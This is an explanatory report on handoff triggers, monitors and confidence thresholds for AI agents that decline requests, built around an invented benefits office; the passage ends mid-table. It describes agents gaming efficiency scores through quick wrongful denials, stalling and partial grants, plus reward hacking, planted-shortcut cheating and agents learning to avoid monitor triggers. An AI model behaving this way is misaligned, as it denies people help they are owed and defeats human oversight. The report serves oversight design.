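# Runtime triggers and mandatory human handoff for AI agents that decline requests

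## What counts as declining, and how a handoff rule works

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over several steps. It reads records, calls tools such as a database or a payment system, asks for missing information and makes changes on someone's behalf. Companies and public offices use agents to answer customers, process refunds and handle claims, but some people don't get the help they asked for. A handoff rule covers these cases. While the agent runs, software checks for certain conditions, and when one is met, the case passes from the agent to a person or another system that can decide it.

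*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a company's draft standard for people and agents who share work, describes this kind of agent, the "operational agent", as one that works inside a contract. The contract sets what work the agent may do, who delegated it, when the agent must ask for help and how people review its output. A handoff rule is the part of the contract about asking for help, except that the agent can't choose whether to ask.

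In this example with invented numbers, a benefits office's support agent handles 10,000 requests a month about applications, renewals, missing payments and changes of address. Without intervention, the agent would wrongly decline 500 of them. The office scores the agent on closed cases and short handling time. Such a score is an efficiency reward, whether it is used for training, performance targets or payment. A closed case earns 1 point, minus 0.02 for each minute spent on it. A grant that takes 20 minutes of checking earns 0.6 points, and a denial after 4 minutes earns 0.92. The score doesn't depend on whether the applicant was entitled to the money, so a quick denial scores higher whenever granting the request would take longer.

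It is less certain how strongly real training pushes agents this way. In the nearest experiment, *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) compared four reward designs for agents that look for ways to gain administrator rights on Linux test machines. A bonus for finishing in fewer rounds lowered success by 8 points at the end of training, though the four designs came within 3 points of each other at their best. The unsuccessful agents failed at their task rather than declining requests.

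There is better evidence that a careless score can reward inaction. τ-bench tests how agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing gets 38% on its airline tasks, because many of them should leave the database unchanged and the scorer can't distinguish a correct refusal from no work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) measured GPT-5 at 30% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 54% on the same tasks. The setups differ and the models are now old, but a score that ranks a working agent below an idle one is a poor training target.

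Public offices had targets that counted only one kind of error long before they used AI agents. In SNAP, the US food-benefit program, the main measure is the payment error rate. It covers only households that received benefits, according to *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* from FNS, the federal agency that runs the program, so a household that a state wrongly turns away adds nothing to it. USDA (2026) put the rate at 10.62% for fiscal 2025, against a threshold of 6%. States at or above the threshold must pay 5% to 15% of benefit costs. States track wrongful denials separately, and the *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* from New Mexico's Health Care Authority (HCA) sets a goal of 1% for those errors.

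### Five forms of decline

A decline is any way an agent ends or blocks a request without giving the help asked for. The word "no" need not appear.

| Form | At the benefits office | What the case file shows |
|---|---|---|
| Stated refusal | The agent tells a caller that it can't help with a backdated claim | A refusal, but only in the transcript |
| Formal denial | The agent sets an application to "denied" and sends the notice | A denial with a reason code |
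| Partial grant | The agent approves $120 a month where the rules give $190 | A grant |
| Early termination | The agent closes the case after one failed record search | "Resolved" |
| Stalling or deflection | The agent asks again for a document already on file, or sends a link to a help page | An open case, or an applicant who went away |

Partial grants, early terminations and stalls are often silent declines, which are not recorded as declines. They add up to under-service, meaning that the agent gives people less overall than they are entitled to, while a manager who counts denials sees nothing unusual.

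The US Social Security Administration's phone line shows how performance figures can leave out stalled requests, with or without AI. Foster, in *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls*, reports an inspector general's finding that about 25 million calls in fiscal 2025 ended in a busy message or a hang-up before the caller got help. The agency's average wait excludes the time of callers who gave up, and it counts those who accept a callback as not having waited on hold. The agency lists faster answering among its successes, with an average wait of 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026, down from 28 two years earlier, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news item that relays its claims. The improvement may well be real, but an agent scored on that average could let the callers who had waited longest hang up without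 hurting its score.

An agent can also end a task early by transferring it. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which describes a runtime checker named JevAct, defines a "hand-off" as either a transfer to a human or a message that nothing more can be done, and treats both as the end of the agent's attempt. That is sensible, since an agent can get rid of hard cases by passing them along. In a stricter sense, a transfer is a handoff only if the person who receives it gets the record and has the power to decide, so a transfer to a general phone line counts as a decline.

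Many declines are correct. An applicant whose income is over the limit, for example, should be denied promptly. A decline is wrongful when the rules the agent is meant to apply required it to grant the request. A handoff rule sends a case to a person when an error is likely enough, or would be harmful enough, to justify a second look, whether or not the agent was wrong.

In fiscal 2023, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) found that state agencies' decisions were inaccurate in 17% of SNAP denials, terminations and suspensions. An office that declined 3,000 of its 10,000 requests and erred at that rate would wrongly decline 510, so the benefits office above isn't unusually bad. The better-known figure of 44.5% isn't comparable to wrongful declines because it also counts late or unclear notices and faulty procedure. For fiscal 2024, FNS's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal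 Year 2024* (2025) gives 43.81% on that broader measure, with states ranging from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia.

### One case from request to record

An applicant asks to renew her food benefit. The agent searches for proof of income, finds none under her new case number, and drafts a denial for missing documents. She had uploaded a pay slip two weeks earlier under her old case number.

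At this point the denial is only a proposal to send a notice and change a database entry. Before either happens, software outside the agent reads the proposal and checks for a trigger. A trigger can be the denial itself, a probability of being right below a set escalation threshold, or a flag from a monitor, a program that checks the agent's outputs for signs of withheld help. In this office, every denial for missing documents goes to a person.

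So the system holds the denial. The entry stays as it was, the notice doesn't go out, and the applicant gets a message that a caseworker is reviewing her renewal. (A program that sits between the agent and the database and can stop or replace the agent's actions is called a shield.) The hold needs a time limit, because a held case stalls if nobody reads it.

A caseworker opens the case, finds the pay slip and approves the renewal. The rule would have worked equally well if she had upheld the denial. If no caseworker is free before the time limit runs out, a fallback system takes over, either another model or a fixed rule such as extending the current benefit for a month. The last step is to record the agent's proposal, the trigger that fired, the person who decided and her reason. Without the proposal, the record would show only an approved renewal, and the office would not learn that its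 agent had been about to refuse it.

Published systems implement parts of this loop. JevAct's version is propose, trigger, check, and then commit or revise. A message in which the agent changes a record or gives up triggers a check, and all other messages go straight through. If the check flags an attempt to give up, the message goes back to the same agent with a list of what it left undone, and the agent tries again. If the agent also gives up in its second message, that message goes out unchecked. No person is involved at any point, so JevAct gives the agent a second chance but is not a handoff rule.

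In the customer-service system of *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), signals from the conversation can only trigger a proposal for a human to take over. Fixed code, rather than the language model, makes the decision, and it tracks clarifications and requests for a human across turns. Shahid and colleagues focus on the log, which they require to distinguish "I should not decide this" from a timeout, a failure or silence. This requirement matters a good deal when declines can be silent, and ordinary support software often fails to meet it.

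Their worked example is a refund case in which the agent proposes a credit above a policy limit and therefore has to ask for review. The limit stops the agent from giving too much. Most runtime safeguards similarly check an action, such as a payment or a deletion, before it happens and block it when in doubt. Blocking doesn't work for triggers on declines, for two reasons. Often there is no action to block, since a stalling agent may send only a polite message or do nothing. And blocking a denial doesn't give the applicant her benefit, so these rules need a person or a fallback system to do the work that the agent didn't do.

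JevAct contains both kinds of check, and the check on giving up takes more work because it has to establish what did not happen, whereas the gate on record changes compares a proposed call with the policy. Keywords pick out messages that might be giving up, and a small model confirms them. The model then works out which problem the customer has and goes through the steps that the policy requires for it. If the problem persists and a required step is still open, the check fires. The most important instruction when the system compiled these checklists was that a condition nobody discussed doesn't count as ruled out. Without it, the check treated the step "enable roaming" as settled for customers whom nobody had asked about travel.

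On phone-support tasks, where agents fail mainly by quitting too early, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight models. *Think Before You Act* doesn't separate the effect of this check from the rest of the system, and the gain vanished when a different model played the customer. The result is an encouraging demonstration that software can look for missing help, but it gives only a weak estimate of how much that improves service.

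### Missed wrongful declines and needless transfers

A trigger can fail to fire when it should, in which case the agent sends a wrongful decline. It can also fire on a case the agent would have handled correctly, and a person then spends time on a needless transfer. Every design involves a tradeoff between these two errors.

Suppose the benefits office has a trigger that catches 90% of its 500 wrongful declines a month but also fires on 10% of the other 9,500 requests. Caseworkers receive 1,400 cases, of which 950, about two thirds, didn't need them, and 50 wrongful declines still get through. The office then makes the trigger stricter, so that it fires on only 1% of the other requests but catches only 60% of the wrongful declines. Needless transfers fall to 95, but the number of people wrongly denied help rises from 50 to 200 a month.

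*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports a triage agent for a regulated field whose handoffs had precision and recall each above 90%, meaning that more than nine in ten of its handoffs were warranted and more than nine in ten warranted handoffs took place. To reach 90% on both, the benefits office could make at most 50 needless transfers, about one for every 190 requests that didn't need a person. That gets harder as wrongful declines become rarer. JevAct's check on giving up ran into this problem in airline service, where it flagged 26% of handoffs in conversations that the agent had otherwise solved, and its developers switched it off there.

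*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) presents a method for turning written policies into small programs, and tests it on both missed and unwarranted escalations. For each support conversation, the test asks whether escalation was warranted and whether the agent escalated, and the agent passes only if the answers match. Escalation is warranted once the customer has raised the same unresolved request three times, in any wording; a message that adds new information doesn't count. Even a rule this short is hard to check by machine. A small model judged 56% of the conversations correctly when it read the policy directly, and 82% when used with the compiled program.

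The rule also misses an applicant who gives up after her second try, and better checking won't fix that. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) argues that the system should start a handoff itself, before a frustrated user has to keep asking for a human, and that companies are wrong to treat a high handoff rate as a failure of the AI. The second point holds only when the transfers are warranted, and it would be fair to complain about 950 needless ones a month.

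### Why a better reward isn't enough

If the efficiency reward causes the trouble, the obvious remedy is to reward correct decisions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) discusses reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. It distinguishes between two repairs, changing what is rewarded and changing the agent's environment to enforce limits the designers left unstated, though it concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. A handoff rule changes the environment, and an office has reasons to want one even if it can also change the reward.

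Rewarding a model for correct decisions requires knowing which decisions were correct. If nobody reviews a denial and the applicant doesn't appeal, the case closes with no sign of error. Handoffs provide the missing information for each case reviewed. Many offices also rent their model and can't retrain it, whereas a check like JevAct's works from outside the model without changing it. Finally, a better reward improves average performance but doesn't catch individual errors. If it cut the wrongful declines from 500 to 100, somebody would still need to catch those 100 errors before the notices went out.

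Telling the agent to behave is easier than any of this but probably not sufficient. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that agents took them in 20.8% to 76.1% of cases, depending on the model. Adding an instruction about valid methods lowered the rate by about 6 points, though one model cheated more with the instruction. Benefit claims are a different kind of work, so the numbers won't carry over, but an office whose only protection is a prompt instruction not to deny eligible people should not expect much from it. A runtime rule applies whether or not the agent follows its instructions, at least until training teaches the agent trigger avoidance, which means keeping the trigger from firing while the applicant still goes without help.

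## Monitors that detect withheld help

A handoff rule needs a detectable trigger, but an agent that withholds help may leave only a friendly message and a closed case. A monitor can use three records. The transcript contains what the agent and the applicant wrote to each other. The tool calls show what the agent looked up or changed, and what the database returned. The account state, saved when the request comes in and again when the agent finishes, shows what the applicant got.

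A monitor that reads only the transcript, without the tool results, will miss much of the help that agents withhold. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) sorted failed customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, into 16 kinds of failure. In one conversation, a shopper gives his user ID, ZIP code and first name, and the agent keeps asking for his last name even though his ID contains it. A monitor can catch that from the transcript alone. In another, a traveler wants to book a ticket for a friend, and the agent won't continue without the friend's date of birth. The agent seems to be carefully following procedure, but an earlier lookup had already returned the date, so a monitor needs the tool results to detect the stall.

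The decline in a third conversation is even harder to detect. A shopper wants to exchange a camera for one with more zoom and otherwise the same specifications. The agent wrongly says that no such camera is available, and the shopper settles for returning the old one. If the return goes through, the account shows a completed transaction and the transcript shows that the customer agreed to it. The monitor would have to search the catalog itself to detect the decline.

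The simplest output is a flag on the case. A better one names the suspected form of decline and points to the evidence, such as "closed with no change to the benefit; pay slip on file under the old case number". A caseworker can check that in a minute, whereas a bare flag makes her reread everything. The monitor can also give a score, so that the office can choose how suspicious a case must look before a person sees it. (The agent's own confidence is a separate signal, with its own problems.)

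### Six signals and what they miss

| Signal | Where the monitor finds it | Forms of decline it catches | Forms it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal wording | Transcript | Stated refusals, and formal denials that the agent announces | Partial grants, early terminations presented as success, polite stalling |
| Denial code | Case database | Formal denials | The other four forms |
| Closed case with no change of state | Account before and after | Early terminations, and stated refusals that end in a closed case | Partial grants, stalling while the case stays open |
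| Repeat contact | Contact history across cases | Any form, if the applicant comes back | Any form, if she gives up or doesn't know she was entitled to more |
| Abandonment | Session log and open requests | Stalling, and some stated refusals | Any form in which the applicant stays to the end and accepts the answer |
| Ignored request for a person | Transcript and transfer log | Stalling and stated refusals, when the applicant asks for a person | Any form in which she never asks |

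The denial code is the most dependable of these signals because the agent can't formally deny an application without setting it. It is also set before the notice goes out, so the system can still hold the denial. Refusal wording also appears early, but it is less reliable because an agent can refuse without using any of the listed phrases. The office still has to check the flagged cases, since neither signal separates a wrongful decline from a correct one.

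Checking for a change of state works best when the correct change is known. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on 213 scenarios, each with a correct final state of the database. The agent completes a task only if the final state matches exactly, so a missing change fails the task, as a wrong one does. A benefits office has no such answer key for live cases. Its monitor can check only whether anything changed, and many requests, such as a question about a deadline, should close with no change. The monitor therefore needs to identify the type of request before an unchanged account means much.

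When an agent stalls in a case that is still open, there is no final state to compare, so a monitor has to judge the conversation. Bogavelli and colleagues use a language model to rate whether the agent moves toward a solution or repeats itself, forgets what the caller told it and backtracks. On this and their three other model-judged measures, agreement with human linguists ranged from 0.78 to 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is high enough to make a model judge a plausible monitor for stalling.

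Repeat contact catches the widest range of cases, but it comes late. By the time an applicant calls again, she may have gone two weeks without food benefits, and the office can only reopen the case. The monitor also has to recognize that two contacts concern the same need, which is difficult when the office has given one person two case numbers, as with the misfiled pay slip. Abandonment also comes late, and it is ambiguous because people stop writing once they have their answer too. It becomes informative when the request is still open.

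No signal in the table reliably catches a partial grant, and the applicant may well be pleased with it. The only dependable check is to work out the entitlement again and compare it with the amount granted. Ordinary software can do this for every case if a formula sets the amount, but if the amount depends on judgment, the monitor has to redo the agent's work and could make the same mistake.

### SCOPE: was a handoff due, and did it happen?

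SCOPE, Mazza and Levi's method for turning written policies into small programs, gives a worked example of a monitor for missed handoffs. It is hard for a model to judge whether the agent handled escalation correctly because it has to answer two questions and compare the answers in one step. One version of the program that SCOPE produced separates the two questions.

A small model first receives the whole conversation and applies the rule of three requests. Under its instructions, a customer repeats a request if she complains that the agent's suggestion didn't work, or if she refuses to answer a clarifying question and then makes the original request again. The model must count the requests itself, regardless of how many the customer claims to have made.

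The small model then receives only the agent's final reply and decides whether that reply connects the customer with a person. A live transfer or a ticket that a human specialist will handle counts. A phone number or a link to a general help page does not, just as a transfer to a general phone line is treated as a decline. Ordinary code then compares the two answers.

| | Agent escalated | Agent did not escalate |
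|---|---|---|
| Escalation warranted | Correct handoff (74 test conversations) | Missed handoff (69) |
| Escalation not warranted | Needless transfer (70) | Correctly kept (73) |

The final verdict is only pass or fail, so it doesn't distinguish missed handoffs from needless transfers. An office would want to tell them apart, since missed handoffs harm applicants and needless transfers waste caseworkers' time. The office can do this because the program records both answers.

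To write the program, a large model starts with the policy as a single question and runs it on labeled conversations (85 for this task). It checks which answers caused each mistake, then rewords or splits the questions. Another model generates conversations on which the current program and the policy are likely to disagree, and these join the training set if a separate reader of the policy gives them the intended labels. After at most eight rounds, a cheap model can run the finished program without the large models.

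Accuracy on the 286 test conversations depended heavily on the model that ran the check. AFlow, in the last column, is a rival method that also builds programs out of model calls.

| Model running the check | Reads the policy directly | SCOPE | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 56% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 95% | 87% |

The test set is almost evenly balanced, so 56% is barely better than chance. Splitting the question is clearly helpful, though AFlow did better on two of the three models. AFlow had an advantage because its prompts could make the model reason before answering, while SCOPE's could not. The invented conversations made no difference on this task, although they raised accuracy on the three other policies that Mazza and Levi tested. When five other models ran the program written for GPT-5.4 nano, accuracy ranged from 72%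 to 91%, so an office can't assume that a monitor that works on one model will work on the model it uses.

Cost matters because a monitor has to read every conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model that reasons before answering, scored 78% when given the escalation policy directly. Mazza and Levi estimate that running the compiled program on an inexpensive model costs about one forty-sixth as much.

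One of the invented conversations shows the limits of the rule itself. A customer asks for a refund on a blender that hasn't arrived. The agent tells him to check the tracking page, which now lists the parcel as delivered and signed for, so he asks again. The agent suggests asking the neighbors. The customer says he already has and wants his refund. The agent logs a report and tells him to wait three to five business days.

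At that stage, SCOPE's program counted three requests and marked the missing handoff as an error. Under the policy, the program was wrong, because the tracking update turned a lost parcel into a disputed delivery. The customer's second message therefore brought new information and didn't count as a repeat. A perfect monitor would have passed this conversation, even though the customer asked for his money three times and didn't get it. SCOPE measures whether the agent followed the escalation rule, not whether the customer got what he was owed. It also checks each conversation separately, so an applicant who asks once a week for three weeks never reaches the limit.

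### Repetition, delay and fixed limits

Other monitors track how the agent behaves instead of what the customer says. *Agentic Metacognition* adds a small second program that follows an agent's plan, recent actions and next tool call, and takes over when it predicts failure. One trigger fires when the agent repeats the same call with the same inputs more than, say, three times, another when a task needs delicate judgment, touches several systems or carries high stakes, and a third when a task or a single call takes unusually long.

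These triggers suit an agent that is stuck, and they would catch some kinds of stalling. They work poorly for an agent rewarded for efficiency, because its typical wrongful decline is quick and involves too few lookups, so it doesn't set off the repetition and delay triggers. In the benefits office, where a proper grant takes 20 minutes and a denial takes 4, the monitor should look for short cases. An office could reverse the delay trigger to flag denials that came faster than anyone could have checked the file.

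The design is reasonable, but the reported results are very weak evidence that it works. *Agentic Metacognition* credits the monitor with raising success from 75.78% of 512 runs without it to 83.56% of 517 runs with it. But the monitored runs included only three handoffs, one of which succeeded. Even if all three had succeeded, they would account for about 0.6 of the 7.8 percentage points, so the rest must have come from something other than people taking over. The runs without the monitor also averaged about 10 microseconds each, which is too fast for any call to a language model, so the "agent" was presumably a script standing in for one.

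A monitor also needs a rule for what happens after it detects a signal. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes a live customer-service system in which a language model can only propose a handoff. Fixed code makes the decision by comparing the number of clarifying questions and the number of requests for a person with set limits.

This means the model can't argue its way past the limit, and a single message containing the word "agent" doesn't send the customer to a queue. Counting clarifications also curbs stalling directly, because the code limits how many the model can ask for.

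The drawback is that the system may, by design, ignore a customer's first request for a person. The counters also reset when the conversation moves to a new topic, so that information from one problem doesn't leak into another. If a customer mentions a second problem between two requests for a person, the first request may no longer count.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* treats the limits as settings and makes no experimental claims about them. A review after launch judged 89.52% of the new system's sessions correct, compared with 79.00% for the older one, but these figures cover the whole system, not just the handoffs. The feedback collected after each transfer may be the most useful part for a monitor. The support worker sees the help articles and rules the agent had available, and marks whether the right article was ranked too low, a rule was misleading, the agent chose badly, or no article covered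 the question. Each handoff then yields a labeled example of what went wrong, which an office could use to improve both its monitor and its agent.

### False alarms and missed cases

Suppose the benefits office, which wrongly declines 500 of its 10,000 cases a month, runs a monitor that flags 80% of the wrongful declines (a sensitivity of 80%) and 10% of the other cases (a specificity of 90%).

- Wrongful declines flagged: 0.80 × 500 = 400
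- Other cases flagged: 0.10 × 9,500 = 950
- All flags: 400 + 950 = 1,350
- Share of flags that are real: 400 ÷ 1,350 = about 30%
- Wrongful declines missed: 500 − 400 = 100

About seven in ten flagged cases are false alarms, although the monitor classifies about nine in ten cases correctly overall. Correct cases outnumber wrongful declines by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among correct cases produces more flags than a high detection rate among wrongful declines. At 15 minutes a case, reviewing the flags takes about 340 hours a month, including nearly 240 spent on false alarms. If the monitor's specificity were 99%, 81% of flags would be real.

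The same arithmetic applies to SCOPE's accuracy figures, which come from a test set where half the conversations were mishandled. If only 5% were mishandled, and the program erred equally often on good and bad conversations, about 19% of its flags would be correct at 82% accuracy, and half would be correct at 95% accuracy. The office therefore needs to know how common wrongful declines are before it can use a monitor's accuracy on a balanced test set to estimate caseworkers' workload.

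The 100 missed cases are a harder problem because they are mixed in with the rest of the 8,650 unflagged cases, at a rate of about one in 87. A caseworker who reads 100 unflagged cases at random has a 31% chance of finding no wrongful declines. She has to read about 260 to be 95% sure of finding at least one.

Estimating the number of wrongful declines takes far more reading. A random sample of 500 cases will usually turn up between 2 and 10, which implies a total of about 35 to 170 in the whole pile. To estimate the total to within 25 either way, the office would have to read about 3,300 cases, more than twice as many as the monitor flagged. A sample gives only an estimate, so to find and pay 90 of the 100 people, caseworkers would have to read about 90% of the pile.

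More sensitive monitors make this harder. At 95% sensitivity, a monitor would miss only 25 wrongful declines, but they would make up just one in 343 of the unflagged cases.

An office has to sample unflagged cases because reading only flagged ones shows how many flags are correct, but not what the monitor misses. A monitor that caught only stated refusals could be right about nearly every flag and still miss every partial grant. The office can read fewer cases by sampling where missed declines are more likely. If 1,500 of the unflagged cases closed with no change of state, and these included 60 of the 100 wrongful declines the monitor missed, one in 25 would be wrongful, and reading about 75 would almost certainly find one. But targeted samples find only the kinds of decline that somebody thought of, so some of the sampling has to stay random. Random sampling also acts as a deterrent.

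### Needless transfers in benchmarks

Benchmarks increasingly treat an unwarranted transfer as a failure. One of the 16 kinds of failure in Kantharuban and Mueller is "unnecessary escalation", where the agent transfers a customer although it could have completed or refused the request itself, or keeps transferring the customer until they are trapped. In their example, a shopper has exchanged an item and wants the price difference on a gift card instead of through PayPal. The agent correctly explains that it can't change a completed exchange. When he says this isn't fair and asks again, the agent transfers him. Kantharuban and Mueller count this as a failure because the agent should have restated the policy or closed the request.

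The transfer was unnecessary in the sense that the agent had already handled the case correctly. But a runtime rule has to be applied before anyone knows whether a refusal is correct, and an office that sends every contested refusal to a person would want this transfer. An agent trained to avoid "unnecessary escalation" as the benchmark defines it might learn to repeat its refusal when a customer objects, which is fine if the refusal is correct but stalls the customer if it is wrong.

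Counting transfers can also misidentify the step that went wrong. In another example from Kantharuban and Mueller, a shopper wants to change both an item and the delivery address on an order. The agent changes the item first, which locks the order, so it can't change the address and has to transfer the shopper. They classify this as an action taken too early, which seems right, since a transfer was by then the best option left. A language model assigned most of these labels, after a researcher had reviewed three batches of 100. The researcher changed only one label in the last batch, but checking suggested labels tends to produce more agreement than labeling from scratch.

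Benchmarks are much less useful for estimating how often needless transfers happen in practice. SCOPE's test set contains 70 needless transfers, about a quarter of its cases, because Mazza and Levi built a balanced set. Scoring only the final database can't distinguish a needless transfer from a correct refusal, since both leave the database in the same state.

### Why simulated users are a poor test

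Most of these benchmarks use a language model to play the customer, which is cheap and repeatable but removes much of what a monitor for withheld help has to detect. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, showed little frustration or uncertainty, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake instead of objecting. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to real users, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

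Repeated requests, complaints and demands to speak to a person are three of the more useful signs that an agent is withholding help. Simulated customers tend to change course politely after a wrongful refusal, without showing any of these signs. Testing on simulated conversations therefore gives a monitor few chances to detect them, and the measured sensitivity probably won't carry over to real people.

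Simulated customers also rate conversations too favorably. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations in place of the human participants, it overestimated overall quality by 18% of the scale. The survey that Zhou and colleagues gave to people separated "the task failed" from "policy prevented the task and the agent explained this correctly". That distinction is worth copying, because a monitor trained on labels that merge the two would learn to flag correct denials.

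Simulated users can make an agent's success rate look too high or too low, which makes the error hard to correct for. Zhou and colleagues found that simulation inflates success rates. But in Kantharuban and Mueller, the agent succeeded 61% of the time with real people and 40%, 70% and 40% of the time with ordinary simulated users, depending on which model played the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found errors in both directions within one benchmark. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Changing only the model that played the customer moved overall success by up to 9 points. That fits the earlier finding that JevAct's gain on phone-support tasks vanished with a different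 simulated customer.

Simulators are worse still at reproducing particular failures. Kantharuban and Mueller built a method that uses recorded sessions to make a simulator imitate a real user's manner, and it brought the overall mix of failures closer to the real one on two of three models. But when the agent failed both the real person and the simulated copy, the score for matching the kind of failure was at most 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match. An office therefore can't rely on simulated customers to measure how often its agent transfers people needlessly or gets stuck on identification.

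Bogavelli and colleagues automatically check every simulated call and rerun those in which the simulated caller strayed from its instructions, which were 12.0% of calls in a sample of four systems. Human reviewers found all 50 of the calls they examined realistic. These checks keep the simulator's mistakes from counting against the agent, but they don't show that the simulated callers, as a group, complain or give up as often as real people do.

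The errors are also uneven across users. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. The study used only 18 shopping tasks and a 2024 model, GPT-4o, so the size of the difference may not hold for current agents. Even so, an office that uses simulated conversations to set its monitor's limits risks tuning the monitor to the applicants whom the agent already serves best. The office should check the monitor's sensitivity separately for each group on real cases.

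## Escalating when confidence is low

Besides acting on a monitor's flags, an office can estimate the probability that the agent's proposed decision is right and send a person every case where it falls below a threshold. The estimate may come from the agent, a separate model or the office's record of similar cases. The threshold depends on how much effort a review takes and how much harm a mistake would do.

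### The basic rule

Let c_l be the labor cost of a review and c_w the cost of a wrong decision, and let a correct decision cost nothing. The agent is right with probability p. If it acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If it hands the case over to a reviewer who never errs, the cost is c_l. The handoff is cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which means p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

If a review costs 20 and an error costs 80, the confidence threshold for acting without review is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. When an agent is 60% likely to be right, acting alone has an expected cost of 32, so a review saves 12. At 90%, the expected cost of acting alone is 8, so a review wastes 12. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold does as well if the agent's probabilities are accurate. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so an office can measure both in dollars, staff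 minutes or any other unit.

The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957) designed a character-reading system by weighting errors, rejections and correct readings, and returned to the tradeoff between errors and rejections in 1970. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c, the machine should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident, which is the same rule. This work gave every rejection the same loss, regardless of who handled the case afterwards. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that fixed loss with the next decision-maker's actual errors and called the result "learning to defer". Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then found a way to train the predictor and the deferral rule together that leads to the best possible rule, given enough data and a flexible enough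 model. Later work extends the method to several experts, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lists some of it.

### When a wrongful denial costs more than a wrongful grant

The basic rule treats all errors as equally bad, which doesn't suit a benefits office. Overpaying an applicant by a month costs some money, but wrongly denying her may leave her without food. Suppose we assign a loss of 20 to a review, 80 to a wrongful grant and 1,000 to a wrongful denial, and let q be the probability that the request should be granted.

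| Action | Expected cost | q = 0.01 | q = 0.30 | q = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant alone | 80 × (1 − q) | 79.2 | 56 | 8 |
| Deny alone | 1,000 × q | 10 | 300 | 900 |
| Send to a caseworker | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the agent grants a request on its own, the expected cost is 80 × (1 − q), which is no more than the review cost of 20 when q is at least 0.75. If it denies the request on its own, the expected cost is 1,000 × q, which is no more than 20 when q is at most 0.02. The agent must escalate when q is between 0.02 and 0.75.

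The agent may grant when it is 75% sure but may deny only when it is 98% sure. If both thresholds were 75%, it could deny an applicant who had a one-in-four chance of being entitled, with an expected loss of 250. Raising both to 98% would prevent that, but would also send caseworkers many grants that the agent could have made safely.

If three in ten applicants whose documents seem to be missing are in fact entitled, the agent is probably right to deny the renewal with the misfiled pay slip. But the denial still has an expected cost of 300, so a person should decide the case. An average SNAP denial should also go to a person, because at the 17% error rate that federal reviewers found, its expected cost is 170, more than eight times the cost of a review. An agent no more accurate than the state agencies should therefore hand over every denial, unless something in the file makes the case much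 clearer than average.

The middle region shrinks as the cost of a review rises. With these error costs, it disappears once a review costs more than about 74, and the agent should then grant whenever q is above 0.074. The same cutoff applies when no caseworker is free. The agent should then grant even a request that is 90% likely to be undeserving, because these costs treat a wrongful denial as 12.5 times as bad as a wrongful grant. Anyone who finds that result absurd probably disagrees with that ratio.

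Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, showed on real data how the range of scores that triggers a referral depends on the cost of errors. He trained a small neural network on 768 medical records to diagnose diabetes, then tried seven sets of error costs while keeping the cost of referring a patient for another test fixed. In four of the seven, referring anyone was not worth the cost. When he doubled the error costs in the last of those four, a narrow referral range appeared, from 0.20 to 0.25. When he raised them a further fourfold, the range widened to 0.10 to 0.90, and the program referred 70% of the diabetic patients and 57% of the healthy ones in a small test set.

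Keeping the costs separate from the probability lets an office change its priorities without retraining anything. *CATWAY* (2026), which applies a similar rule to robots that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, points out that the confidence estimate describes the model, while the costs describe the operator's priorities.

The rule can also hide a questionable priority in a technical setting. If the office set the cost of a wrongful denial at 80, the same as a wrongful grant, the agent could deny on its own at any q up to 0.25. If the office set it below 20, no denial would ever be worth reviewing. An office that based its costs on SNAP's payment error rate, which ignores wrongful denials, would be close to this second case. The cost of a wrongful denial is the most important number in the rule, and the office should publish it.

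### An imperfect reviewer

The rule so far assumes the caseworker is always right. If she is right with probability r, a handoff costs c_l + (1 − r) × c_w, and the threshold drops from 1 − c_l/c_w to r − c_l/c_w. With r = 0.9, c_l = 20 and c_w = 80, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.65.

The effect on the three regions is larger and less obvious. If the caseworker wrongly denies 10% of deserving requests and wrongly grants 10% of undeserving ones, a handoff costs 20 + 100q + 8(1 − q).

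| | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who errs in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent may deny alone | q up to 0.02 | q up to 0.03 |
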